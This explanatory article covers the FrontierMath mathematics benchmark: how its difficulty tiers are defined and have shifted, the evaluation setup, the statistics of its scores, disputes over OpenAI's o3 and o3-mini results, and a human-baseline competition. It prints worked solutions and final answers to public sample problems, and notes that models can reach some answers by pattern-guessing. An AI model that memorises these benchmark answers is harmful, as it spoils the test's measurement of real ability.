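# The difficulty tiers of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark

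## What FrontierMath is and how its tiers are defined

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that measures how well AI systems handle advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks their progress, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and announced it on 8 November 2024. Every model is given the same problems, and its score is the share it gets right. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty. It reports one score for Tiers 1–3 combined, called the base set, and since 2025 it has reported a second score for Tier 4, a smaller and harder set. The contents of the tiers have changed more than once, which affects what the scores measure.

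By late 2024, the best language models scored above 90% on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, which left little room to distinguish between them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that six leading models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each solved under 2% of the new problems, even though they could write and run Python code and had ample time to think. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers looked at some of the research-level problems and had no idea how to solve them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 base problems.

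Besiroglu and colleagues chose mathematics because it demands long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and because a computer can check the result. Automatic checking shaped the format of every problem in the set.

### Two public problems

Epoch AI keeps almost all of the problems unpublished, because a model trained on a problem and its answer could repeat the answer without solving the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* contains five examples with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range.

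The easiest of the five is to count the nonzero solutions of x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. This field has 5^18 elements, about 3.8 trillion, and solutions that are multiples of each other count as one. There are too many candidates to check one by one. The published solution starts with much smaller fields, of 5, 25 and 125 elements, where a short program finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions. It then applies the Weil conjectures, which have been theorems since the 1970s. They imply that six complex numbers associated with the curve determine the count in every field whose size is a power of five. The three small counts determine those six numbers, which give the answer 5^18 + 6·5^9 + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376.

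The numbers 6, 26 and 126 are each one more than the size of their field. This pattern holds for the first five fields in the series but breaks at the sixth. A solver who extrapolated it to the eighteenth would submit 5^18 + 1, which is too small by 11,718,750.

The second-hardest of the five problems asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 such that the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three components, not all of them straight lines. The line x = y is always one component, and for a typical polynomial the rest of the curve forms a single component. The published solution uses group theory to rule out every candidate except the Chebyshev polynomials, up to shifting and rescaling. The problem also requires p to have only odd powers of x, real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and a coefficient of −19 on x, which leaves only one polynomial. The solver submits p(19), a 25-digit integer.

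Those last conditions let a program grade the answer by comparing two integers. The mathematical challenge is to show that only Chebyshev polynomials qualify, but a program cannot easily grade such an argument. A solver who remembers how Chebyshev polynomials behave can therefore submit the right integer without making the argument.

### The four tiers

The five sample problems are labeled from "Low" to "High" by their rank within the set, so a problem's label could change just because Epoch AI added harder ones. A tier, by contrast, is supposed to be a fixed level of mathematics. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* described Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* used the same three descriptions and described Tier 4 as questions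 that would challenge even an academic mathematician.

Expected human effort rises with difficulty. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and problems at the upper end take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. At least some Tier 4 problems take weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on an AI system for working mathematicians, quotes Epoch AI as saying that professors and postdocs wrote the Tier 4 problems as "short-term research projects" and that some might stay unsolved by AI "for decades". Epoch AI's first private set of Tier 4 problems is dated 1 July 2025. By 12 September 2026, AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report.

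The old names no longer fit after Tier 4 was added, because Tiers 3 and 4 could not both be "research level" when Tier 4 was plainly harder. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* used that description only for Tier 4 and described the base set as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. The Tier 3 problems did not become easier, but "research-level mathematics" can refer to different problems in an article from early 2025 and one from 2026.

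| Tier | Description in 2025 | Description in 2026 | Share of base set, November 2024 | Share of base set, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate | Undergraduate (bottom of the range) | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | Graduate | Between the two ends | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | Research | Exploratory, for an advanced graduate student (top of the range) | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | Hard even for academic mathematicians | Research | – | – |

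The mix of difficulty also changed, which matters more for the scores. Besiroglu and colleagues had planned to keep the mix the same as they added problems. In the snapshot of 26 November 2024, which held 180 problems, Tiers 1, 2 and 3 made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the total. In the snapshot of 28 February 2025, which held 300, Epoch AI put them at 20%, 40% and 40%. Tier 3 therefore grew from about 45 problems to about 120. If existing problems kept their tiers, about 75 of the 120 added problems were Tier 3.

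With the later proportions, and writing s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the share that a model solves in each tier, the pooled score is

score = 0.2·s₁ + 0.4·s₂ + 0.4·s₃.

A hypothetical model that solves 60% of Tier 1, 30% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3 would score 32.5% on the November mix but 28% on the February mix, with no change in ability. The formula can also give very different models the same score. On the February mix, a model that solves all of Tier 1, half of Tier 2 and nothing in Tier 3 would score 40%, and so would one that solves 40% of each tier.

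A problem's tier is based on expert reviewers' judgment of how hard it looks to a mathematician, not on how often models or people solve it. The reviewers assess difficulty while checking each problem for errors and ambiguity. The tier reflects more than the knowledge a solver needs, which has a separate "background rating". Epoch AI used both scales to describe 23 problems from a competition for human teams. Eight required no more than undergraduate background, but only about four were in Tier 1 and three in Tier 2, so at least one was rated research level despite requiring only undergraduate knowledge.

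On average, reviewers' difficulty ratings predict which problems AI models find hard. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted the problems that any model had ever solved and found higher rates in the lower tiers. A single run can look different. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post by a former olympiad medallist, cites OpenAI's own test of its model o3-mini, which did almost as well on Tier 3 as on the base set as a whole. The post explains this by saying that some problems at every level turn out to need few ideas. That is a guess about unpublished problems, but it fits with how the tiers were assigned, since rating a problem as hard for people does not test how hard it is for a machine with a vast memory and a Python interpreter.

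### One evaluation from prompt to point

Epoch AI runs most models through the same procedure, which it describes in full in the prompt on its hub, the website where it publishes scores. The model receives one problem and the required type of answer, such as an integer or a symbolic expression. It can reason at any length within its budget, and it has one tool for running Python code and another for submitting a final answer.

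Each call to the Python tool may run for at most 30 seconds. Nothing carries over between calls, so the model must import libraries and define variables again each time, and it sees only what the code prints. The available libraries include SymPy for symbolic algebra, mpmath for high-precision numbers and galois for arithmetic in finite fields. With these tools, a model can count the solutions in the first sample problem over a field of 125 elements, but it cannot come close to counting them directly over a field of 3.8 trillion. The standard setup does not include web search, although Epoch AI considers searching legitimate because the problems are not online and mathematicians also look up papers.

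Each attempt is limited to 1,000,000 tokens, counting both input and output. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. At 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer in its next message. The final third is reserved so that a long attempt still has a chance to end in a submission.

The model submits its answer as a short Python function named answer(), which takes no input, prints nothing, and must return the answer within 30 seconds. A function is handier than typed text because the answer may be a matrix or a very long number that a few lines of code can construct. A checking program compares the returned object with the known solution. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, with no partial credit for a nearly complete solution.

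Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records how this evaluation setup has changed. The 2024 launch tests used different code, so their result of under 2% is only loosely comparable with later scores. On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running into it, and reran a selection of strong recent models. In an Epoch AI trial a month earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 under the old limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens allowed. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so cut-off attempts can account for at most three of the four extra points, and some of the gain was probably luck.

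Other setups have looser limits. *AI co-mathematician* describes a system that took the Tier 4 test with its own tools and no limit on tokens or on calls to the underlying model. Epoch AI's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves, so the test was fair, but its score isn't directly comparable with one from a standard run.

### Why the answers must be hard to guess

Automatic checking tests only the answer, not the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores the same as a real solution. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore required the problems to be "guessproof", meaning that the answer should be a large number or a complicated object, and the chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics should be below 1%. Reviewers check each problem for this and look for shortcuts.

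The chance of guessing a FrontierMath answer is far below the 1% limit. Answers are typically large integers, such as 3,814,708,984,376, or intricate symbolic numbers, and Epoch AI puts the score of random guessing at approximately zero. Odds of 1% would be too high, because a model that guessed every answer would score 1%, half of the 2% that the best systems stayed under in 2024. Epoch AI also sometimes runs a model many times and counts a problem as solved if any run succeeds. With a 1% chance per run, a model could guess its way to about 27% of the problems in 32 runs.

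An educated guess could still work, and the Chebyshev problem above shows how. A contributor of FrontierMath problems, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, judged that the problems vary greatly in how well they resist such guesses. This contributor had treated guessproofing as a central constraint while writing problems. Another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, said he had not fully absorbed the requirement. If that is typical, some correct answers come from models that found the right pattern but could not have proved it, and the score does not show how many.

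The post also criticizes the format more broadly. Its writer had helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative, because they tend to reward careful calculation by a familiar method, while mathematicians mostly prove things. The writer's evidence was that in early 2025 o3-mini did well on numerical contests but failed at proofs that a good ninth-grader could manage. We can infer little from this about the abilities of later models. The criticism of the format still applies, because a FrontierMath score at any tier measures how often a model reaches the right final object, and assessing proofs would require a different test.

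### Problem counts and the size of chance

Epoch AI has published two main versions of the problem set. Version 2 replaced version 1 on 12 June 2026, after a review that corrected many problems and removed twelve. In both versions, ten base problems and two Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI computes its official scores on the rest, the private set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still gave these counts for version 2 on 17 November 2026.

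| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, all problems | 300 | 50 |
| Version 1, private set | 290 | 48 |
| Version 2, all problems | 295 | 43 |
| Version 2, private set | 285 | 41 |
| Value of one problem, version 2 private set | 0.35 points | 2.4 points |

The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single run through the set. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N runs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model will usually solve somewhat different problems in a second run. Scores also vary by chance with the choice of problems. If the mathematicians had written a different 41 problems of equal difficulty for Tier 4, a given model would have solved a few more or a few fewer.

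The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For right-or-wrong scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of problems solved and n the number of problems. As a rule of thumb, the score that a model would reach on an endless supply of similar problems lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time.

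Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved nine of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1, or 19%. The standard error is √(0.19 × 0.81/48) ≈ 0.057, or roughly 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 8% to 30%. The same model scored 38% on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3, with a standard error of 3 points.

Faults in the testing itself can also affect the score. During the Tier 4 run, three of the 48 attempts never finished because the connection to Google's servers kept failing. Epoch AI marked them as wrong after at least ten retries each. Had the model solved all three, its score would have been 25%. The failed connections could therefore have lowered the score by as much as the standard error, and the formula for that error doesn't account for them or for mistakes in the answer key.

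The formula assumes that the problems are independent. When questions come in related groups, the true error can be larger, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports one case where it was more than three times as large. The formula also gives an error of zero for a model that solves 41 out of 41 problems, even though that model might still miss a similar problem.

Tier 4 has far fewer problems than Tiers 1–3, so it takes a larger gap in scores to distinguish two models. If two models both score near 50% on version 2, and their results are treated as independent, a gap of about 8 points (24 problems) on Tiers 1–3 is larger than chance would ordinarily produce. On Tier 4, the gap has to reach about 22 points (nine of 41 problems). The real thresholds are usually somewhat lower, because both models face the same problems and tend to fail the same ones. Even so, a second run could easily reverse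 a lead of one or two problems on Tier 4.

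## OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini scores: one percentage for three levels of difficulty

In a livestream in December 2024, a month after the launch of FrontierMath, OpenAI presented its model o3 and reported that it scored 25.2% on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored above 2%. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI could let it work longer by using more computing power on each problem. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen said in the livestream that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

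The announcement also contained a lower score for o3, of 10% or less. News headlines used the higher score, 25.2%, which Fortune (2025) described as "a shade over 25%". OpenAI had used the November 2024 version of the benchmark, which had 180 problems, so 25.2% corresponds to about 45 of them. No whole number of problems gives exactly 25.2% (45 would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%), so the score may have been an average over several runs.

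### What a score of 25% could mean

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, then explained publicly that about a quarter of the problems were Tier 1. A quarter was also the share that o3 had solved, so perhaps o3 had cleared the easiest tier and failed at everything else. The arithmetic allows this, but it allows very different results too. With the mix of November 2024, the pooled score was

score = 0.25·s₁ + 0.5·s₂ + 0.25·s₃,

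and every row below adds up to 45 of the 180 problems, or 25%.

| Hypothetical result | Tier 1 (45 problems) | Tier 2 (90 problems) | Tier 3 (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tier 1, nothing else | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of every tier | 11 | 23 | 11 |
| Solved problems split 40/50/10 | 18 | 22 | 5 |

The split in the last row comes from Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as quoted in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a Second Thoughts blog post about o3. Glazer said that about 40% of the problems Epoch AI had seen models solve were Tier 1, 50% were Tier 2 and 10% were Tier 3. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test, so the split may not hold for o3.

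If o3 did no better on harder tiers than on easier ones, it solved between 25% and 100% of Tier 1, at most 33% of Tier 2, and at most 25% of Tier 3. It would reach 33% on Tier 2 if it did equally well on Tiers 1 and 2 and solved nothing in Tier 3. The standard error on 180 problems is only about 3 points, so a reader could safely conclude that o3 was much better than its predecessors, but not that it had solved any Tier 3 problems.

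Even a count of solved problems by tier would have needed careful interpretation. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 "solutions", and many in Tier 2, came from heuristic shortcuts rather than real mathematical understanding.

### The conflict over o3-mini

On 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, and this time reported a separate score for one tier. With high reasoning effort and a Python tool, o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including over 28% of those in Tier 3. OpenAI called the numbers provisional.

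If we take o3-mini's scores of 32% overall and 28% on Tier 3 as exact and use the November mix, it must have solved about 33% of Tiers 1 and 2 combined. If it also did at least as well on each easier tier as on the next one up, its Tier 1 rate was between 33% and 44%. For o3, which had no separate Tier 3 figure, the same reasoning allowed any Tier 1 rate from 25% to 100%. So in OpenAI's test, o3-mini solved roughly a third of the problems across all three tiers, rather than nearly all of Tier 1 and few of the rest.

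Epoch AI's results differed from OpenAI's in both the score and the tiers that the correct answers came from. In Epoch's own run at high effort, o3-mini scored 11%. In a run at medium effort, the model solved Tier 1 problems far more often than problems in Tiers 2 and 3.

The same thing happened with o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025. Epoch AI measured the released model at about 10%. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse listed it third in Epoch AI's results, just behind o3-mini. Their order means little, because one percentage point on 290 problems is about three problems.

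| Model | Tester | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version, high computing power | OpenAI | 180 | 25.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort, Python tool | OpenAI | 180 | over 32% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | 290 | 11% |
| o3, as released in April 2025 | Epoch AI | 290 | about 10% |

### Why the scores differ

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The two o3-mini scores differ by 21 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. Epoch AI lists three possible causes. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, organizes its attempts and selects an answer. It may have allowed more computing time. It also tested on the 180 problems of November 2024, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems of February 2025. Another possible cause of the o3 gap is that OpenAI released a different model from the one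 it had tested.

The change of problems explains at most part of the gap. To score 32% on 180 problems, o3-mini needed about 58 correct answers. At most ten of the 180 later became public and left the private set. If the rest stayed in, o3-mini would have kept at least 48 correct answers, or 17% of 290, even if it had failed every new problem. For o3 the same calculation gives 12%, close to what Epoch AI measured, but it assumes that o3 failed all the new problems, about 45 of which were in Tiers 1 and 2.

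Computing time and scaffolding probably mattered more. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included a low score of 10% or less next to the high one, and Epoch AI's results are close to the low scores. With eight tries per problem, o3-mini reached 20%. The Python tool cannot explain the difference between OpenAI's 32% and Epoch AI's 11%, because Epoch AI's setup also includes one. Glazer had the reasoning traces (the text the model wrote while working) from the high-scoring o3-mini run and described them as extremely long. The model often caught its own errors, backtracked and tried again until it settled on an answer. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get this performance from the model.

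There is good evidence that o3 itself had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of visual puzzles, had tested o3 before its release. BusinessGhana quotes the foundation as saying that the public o3 "is a different model" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and everyday use, which might change benchmark results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did significantly worse on the foundation's puzzles, which are unrelated to FrontierMath's choice of problems.

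The model, the computing power and the problems all changed between OpenAI's test of o3 and Epoch AI's, and it is still unknown how much each change affected the score. Separating the effects would take a series of runs that changed one of them at a time.

### Matolcsi's critique

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by the former olympiad medallist David Matolcsi, begins the day after OpenAI announced o3's score, when Matolcsi asked Glazer what to make of it. Glazer was shocked too, and wrongly expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a high school contest of six problems requiring written proofs.

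By March 2025 Matolcsi could try o3-mini, whose FrontierMath score was at least as high, but could not get it to solve any recent IMO problem. On KöMaL, a Hungarian high school competition, it solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the hardest, six-point ones. One five-point problem is whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers so that it lands on each exactly once and its jump lengths also include each exactly once. o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong each time, although five Hungarian students, four in ninth grade and one in eighth, had solved the problem.

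Matolcsi allowed that OpenAI might be better at getting good work out of the model, but attributed most of the discrepancy to the problems, partly because of the Tier 3 result. The model scored about the same on olympiad-level and research-level problems. Matolcsi guessed that it was neither as good as a bright high school student nor as good as a researcher, and that it had solved the problems in each tier that needed few ideas. If so, the tiers do not track what is hard for a model.

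Epoch AI's rating method suggests how this could happen. Reviewers rate the background knowledge a problem requires and estimate how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas ("creativity") and how many more to compute the answer from them ("execution"). A computer can quickly do calculations that would take a person days, so a problem with a high execution rating can still be easy for a model.

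But the numbers only weakly support Matolcsi's conclusion. Tier 3 had about 45 problems in the version OpenAI used, and o3-mini scored 28% on those and about 33% on the other 135. The standard error of that 5-point gap is about 8 points, so the results are compatible with no difference between the tiers and with a 20-point difference. Matolcsi acknowledged in a footnote that Epoch AI's own tests showed models doing significantly worse on Tier 3 than on Tier 1.

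Matolcsi also argued, independently of the Tier 3 figure, that outsiders would struggle to interpret a higher score. If the next model scored 60%, it might have improved only from an eighth-grader's level to a ninth-grader's at proofs and solved more of the easy problems. Or o3-mini might already have solved nearly all the problems that were simpler than intended, in which case the next 30 percentage points would require research-level thinking. Someone who could read the problems might be able to tell which, but outsiders see only a handful of samples, most of which take specialist knowledge to judge. Matolcsi granted that the scores were still useful for comparing models.

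Matolcsi cited a misprint in the first sample problem as evidence that few people had studied even the samples. The problem defines a set of primes, Sₓ, and asks about its density, meaning the share of all primes that belong to it. The printed formula divided the size of Sₓ by the number of primes up to x. But Sₓ is probably infinite, so the fraction has no value. The intended formula divides the number of primes in Sₓ up to some bound t by the number of all primes up to t, and takes the limit as t grows. Matolcsi needed five minutes to see that the problem made no sense as printed. It had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the error.

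### The replies

Glazer conceded in the comments under the post that Epoch AI did not know what OpenAI's higher scores represented, and suggested extreme computing power, tools, scaffolding or a majority vote among several answers as possible explanations. Glazer also no longer thought that the publicly available performance was enough to "crush" IMO problems. Matolcsi had doubted that o3-mini could distinguish its good arguments from its bad ones, but the account of the long reasoning traces changed Matolcsi's mind. Matolcsi added a note to the post but kept the main objection that the public still could not tell what 32% meant.

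Glazer agreed that secrecy made the results harder for the public to interpret and was not sure it was worth the trouble. For future projects, Glazer raised the idea of collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing all the models on them at once and then publishing everything. Matolcsi liked this and suggested using proofs, which experienced competition graders could mark. Publishing everything would answer the complaint about unseen problems, but the difficulty can vary between monthly sets, which makes it harder to compare models tested in different months.

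The mathematician who had written the misprinted problem also took part, thanked Matolcsi for finding the error and said that Epoch AI had fixed it. The mathematician thought "nonsense" was too strong a word for the problem as a whole, because models had reportedly tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers and so must have understood the intended formula. The mathematician otherwise agreed with Matolcsi, saying that FrontierMath problems differ so much in the depth and breadth of skill they require that it is hard to say what 30%, 60% or 85% would mean. The mathematician also found the grasshopper problem easy and standard, had written training material on the method, and took o3-mini's failure to solve it as a sign of how badly people predict which problems a model will solve.

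Misprints turned out to be more widespread. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected another public sample. Several models had been giving the correct answer to that problem as printed. According to Epoch AI, the June 2026 review corrected 123 of the base problems. All the 2025 scores therefore include some problems on which a model could reason well and still get no credit.

### What later results settled

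A released model eventually reached the level that OpenAI had announced for o3. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had solved 72 of the 290 private problems (24.83%) in Epoch AI's results as of September 2025, nine months after the o3 announcement and on a set with a larger share of Tier 3 problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, still put o3 at around 25%, more than twice what Epoch AI had measured for the released version of o3.

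Glazer's first prediction, that a model scoring 25% would easily win IMO gold, was too optimistic. The closest later test is Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which scored 29% on Tiers 1–3 and reached bronze level at the IMO, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. It still did far better than the o3-mini that Matolcsi had tried. As Matolcsi had warned, models with similar FrontierMath scores differed greatly in their ability to write proofs.

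The weakness in proofs did not last. An experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO, and Scientific American interviewed its developers in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* Matolcsi had recommended prestigious competitions as a measure that outsiders understand better, but this result was also hard to interpret. Epoch AI pointed out that the five problems the AI systems solved were all significantly easier than the hardest one that AlphaProof, an earlier Google system, had solved. The sixth was significantly harder than that, and none of them solved it. With no problem of intermediate difficulty, the contest could not show whether the new systems had overtaken AlphaProof. An olympiad medal is also based on a total score, so its meaning depends on the mix of problems that year.

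Epoch AI's later counts of solved problems confirmed that the higher tiers are, on average, harder for models. But an outsider cannot judge from those counts how impressive a given percentage is by human standards. In the exchange with Matolcsi, Glazer mentioned a plan to find out through a competition at the end of the month, in which people would attempt FrontierMath problems.

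## The MIT competition: a human score reweighted by tier

The competition took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the afternoon of 30 March 2025. In its call for participants, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI said the purpose was to establish a human baseline against which readers could judge models' scores. About forty people took part. They had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for instance through a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong record in competitions.

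Epoch AI put the participants into eight teams of four or five. Most teams were about half undergraduates and half specialists, who had a graduate degree in a field or were working toward a PhD in it. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write code in any language, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

Seven of the problems were "general", meaning that a smart undergraduate could approach them. Epoch AI dropped an eighth because one of the contestants had written it. The other sixteen were "advanced", and Epoch AI matched them to the contestants who specialized in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It deliberately favored problems that needed little background, or background that the contestants had, because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than knowledge. Language models are trained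 on texts from every field that FrontierMath covers, and no person knows all those fields.

A general problem was worth one point and an advanced problem two. A team also got an extra point for each of the five domains (general plus the four advanced fields) in which it solved anything, so a perfect score was 44. A team's first correct answer in topology was therefore worth three points, compared with one for its second general answer. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150. The published results count problems solved rather than points, so a team that spent its afternoon on a three-point problem and failed lowered the human score, even if the scoring made the attempt worthwhile.

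### Two human scores

The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%, or three to six problems. OpenAI's o4-mini at medium reasoning effort, then the best performer on FrontierMath, solved five (22%). It beat the average team by less than one problem, and the standard error on its score is about 9 percentage points, so the result is a statistical tie. In a preliminary run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems.

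At least one team solved about 35% of the problems, or eight of them. Those eight included all five that o4-mini had solved.

The average measures what a team of four or five able people can do in an afternoon. The combined score measures how much of the test at least one team solved, which is generous to the humans. They get up to eight attempts at each problem, like a pass@8 score for a model, while o4-mini had one. A problem also counts as solved even if seven of the eight teams submitted wrong answers, which assumes that somebody can recognize the right one.

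The average is probably too low, since none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI judged that a fair figure for this competition was between the two, around 20–30%.

The teams' correct answers overlapped considerably, so pooling them did not bring together eight very different sets of skills. An average score of 19% over eight teams works out at 35 correct answers, and these covered only eight different problems. On average, four or five teams solved each of the eight, and nobody solved the other fifteen.

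The choice between the two figures also affected how many models outscored humans in a later competition of similar design. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five teams of five people a nominal 4.5 hours for 79 problems from their own benchmark, which ranges from olympiad to research level. The teams could use the internet and computer algebra, but not language models. Together they solved 50.6% of the problems. Of the models tested, only Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 60.8%, but several beat the best single team.

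### Reweighting to the full benchmark

Neither 19% nor 35% can be compared directly with a model's score on the base set, because the competition had a different mix of tiers. Its problems were 13% Tier 2 and 70% Tier 3, while the base set has 40% of each. People would presumably have scored higher on the base set's easier mix.

Epoch AI tried to correct for this by weighting the share of problems solved in each tier of the competition by that tier's share of the base set (20%, 40% and 40%). This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the teams' combined score from 35% to 52%. On that basis, Epoch AI suggested 30–50% as the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath.

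Nobody could check the adjusted human figures, because no team had attempted the whole base set. The adjustment could be checked only for o4-mini, which had. Its reweighted score was about 37%, nearly twice its measured score of 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI reported this in the same article and doubted that the adjustment was "really any good".

### Why the method broke

The tier percentages correspond to four, three and sixteen problems. o4-mini solved five in all, and only one way of dividing five correct answers among the tiers gives 37%:

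0.2 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 0.05 + 0.267 + 0.05 ≈ 0.37.

The same reasoning applies to the teams combined. They solved eight problems, including every problem o4-mini solved, and their reweighted score was 52%. The counts below are inferred from rounded percentages, but no other whole numbers fit.

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Value of one problem after reweighting | Solved by o4-mini | Solved by at least one team |
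|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 points | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 13.3 points | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.5 points | 2 | 2 |

Before reweighting, every problem was worth 4.3 points. Afterwards, one Tier 2 problem was worth more than five Tier 3 problems combined. About 27 of o4-mini's 37 points came from two correct Tier 2 answers. If it had solved one fewer Tier 2 problem, its reweighted score would have been 23%, close to the measured 19%, and if it had solved one more, the score would have been 50%. The human scores are just as sensitive to a single problem. If no team had solved the second Tier 2 problem, the combined score would have dropped from 52% to 38%.

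Reweighting was meant to remove a bias, but it also added noise. The standard error of o4-mini's reweighted score, calculated tier by tier, is about 12 points, compared with 9 before reweighting. The 18-point gap between 37% and 19% is about one and a half standard errors, so bad luck with three problems could explain it.

The three Tier 2 problems also seem to have been unusually easy. o4-mini solved two of them but only one of four in Tier 1, although solve rates normally fall from one tier to the next. If its competition rates of 25% in Tier 1 and 12.5% in Tier 3 were typical of the whole base set, it would have needed to solve only about 23% of Tier 2, not 67%, to reach a total of 19%. Its Tier 2 rate would then fall between the other two, as expected.

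Epoch AI offered the same explanation, that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been relatively easy for their tiers. This is plausible because all the competition's Tier 2 problems came from the general group, which had to be accessible to smart undergraduates, while Tier 2 as a whole is roughly graduate level. A graduate-level problem that an undergraduate can approach is probably not typical, so the three in the competition are a poor guide to the roughly 120 Tier 2 problems in the full base set.

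Each tier covers a range of difficulty, so two problems in the same tier may not be equally hard. Reweighting by tier works only if the problems sampled from each tier are typical of it. A larger competition would have reduced the noise, but its scores would still have been biased if its organizers had chosen the problems by the same rule.

Random selection would have avoided the bias. A sample of 23 problems in the benchmark's own proportions would have had about five in Tier 1 and nine in each of the other two tiers, so the score would not have needed reweighting. But many of those problems would have been in fields that no participant knew, and the results would have depended mainly on who took part.

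Epoch AI also considered a different subset, the eight problems that required no more than undergraduate background. o4-mini solved around half of these, as did the average team, and the teams combined solved 75%. This agrees with the main result, but each of the eight problems is worth 12.5 percentage points, almost as much as a Tier 2 problem in the reweighted score.

### What remains of the human baseline

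Reweighting does not change the order of the scores. The average team, o4-mini and the teams combined scored 19%, 22% and 35% before it, and 30%, 37% and 52% after it. The table shows that o4-mini and the combined teams each solved two Tier 2 problems and two Tier 3 problems. These must be the same problems, because a team had solved every problem that o4-mini solved. The lead of some forty people over one run of a small model therefore came from three Tier 1 problems, which are at roughly undergraduate level.

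The range of 30–50% is much less secure. It is adjusted, while o4-mini's measured 19% is not, so comparing the two does not show that people were well ahead. If the adjustment inflated the human scores as much as it did o4-mini's, a model could have matched the teams well before it reached 30% on the base set. Epoch AI expected AI systems to exceed the range unambiguously by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% late that year, which is within the range, so whether that forecast came true depends on which human figure one accepts.

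Several features of the competition probably held the human scores down. Besides the gaps in each team's expertise, most contestants came from the Boston area, where Epoch AI found few specialists in analysis. Teams also had only about one person-hour per problem if all five members worked separately, and FrontierMath problems typically take a specialist several hours. Contestants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favorite problem, while o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought people would gain substantially from a longer session, citing work on machine learning tasks in which AI performance leveled off and human performance kept rising.

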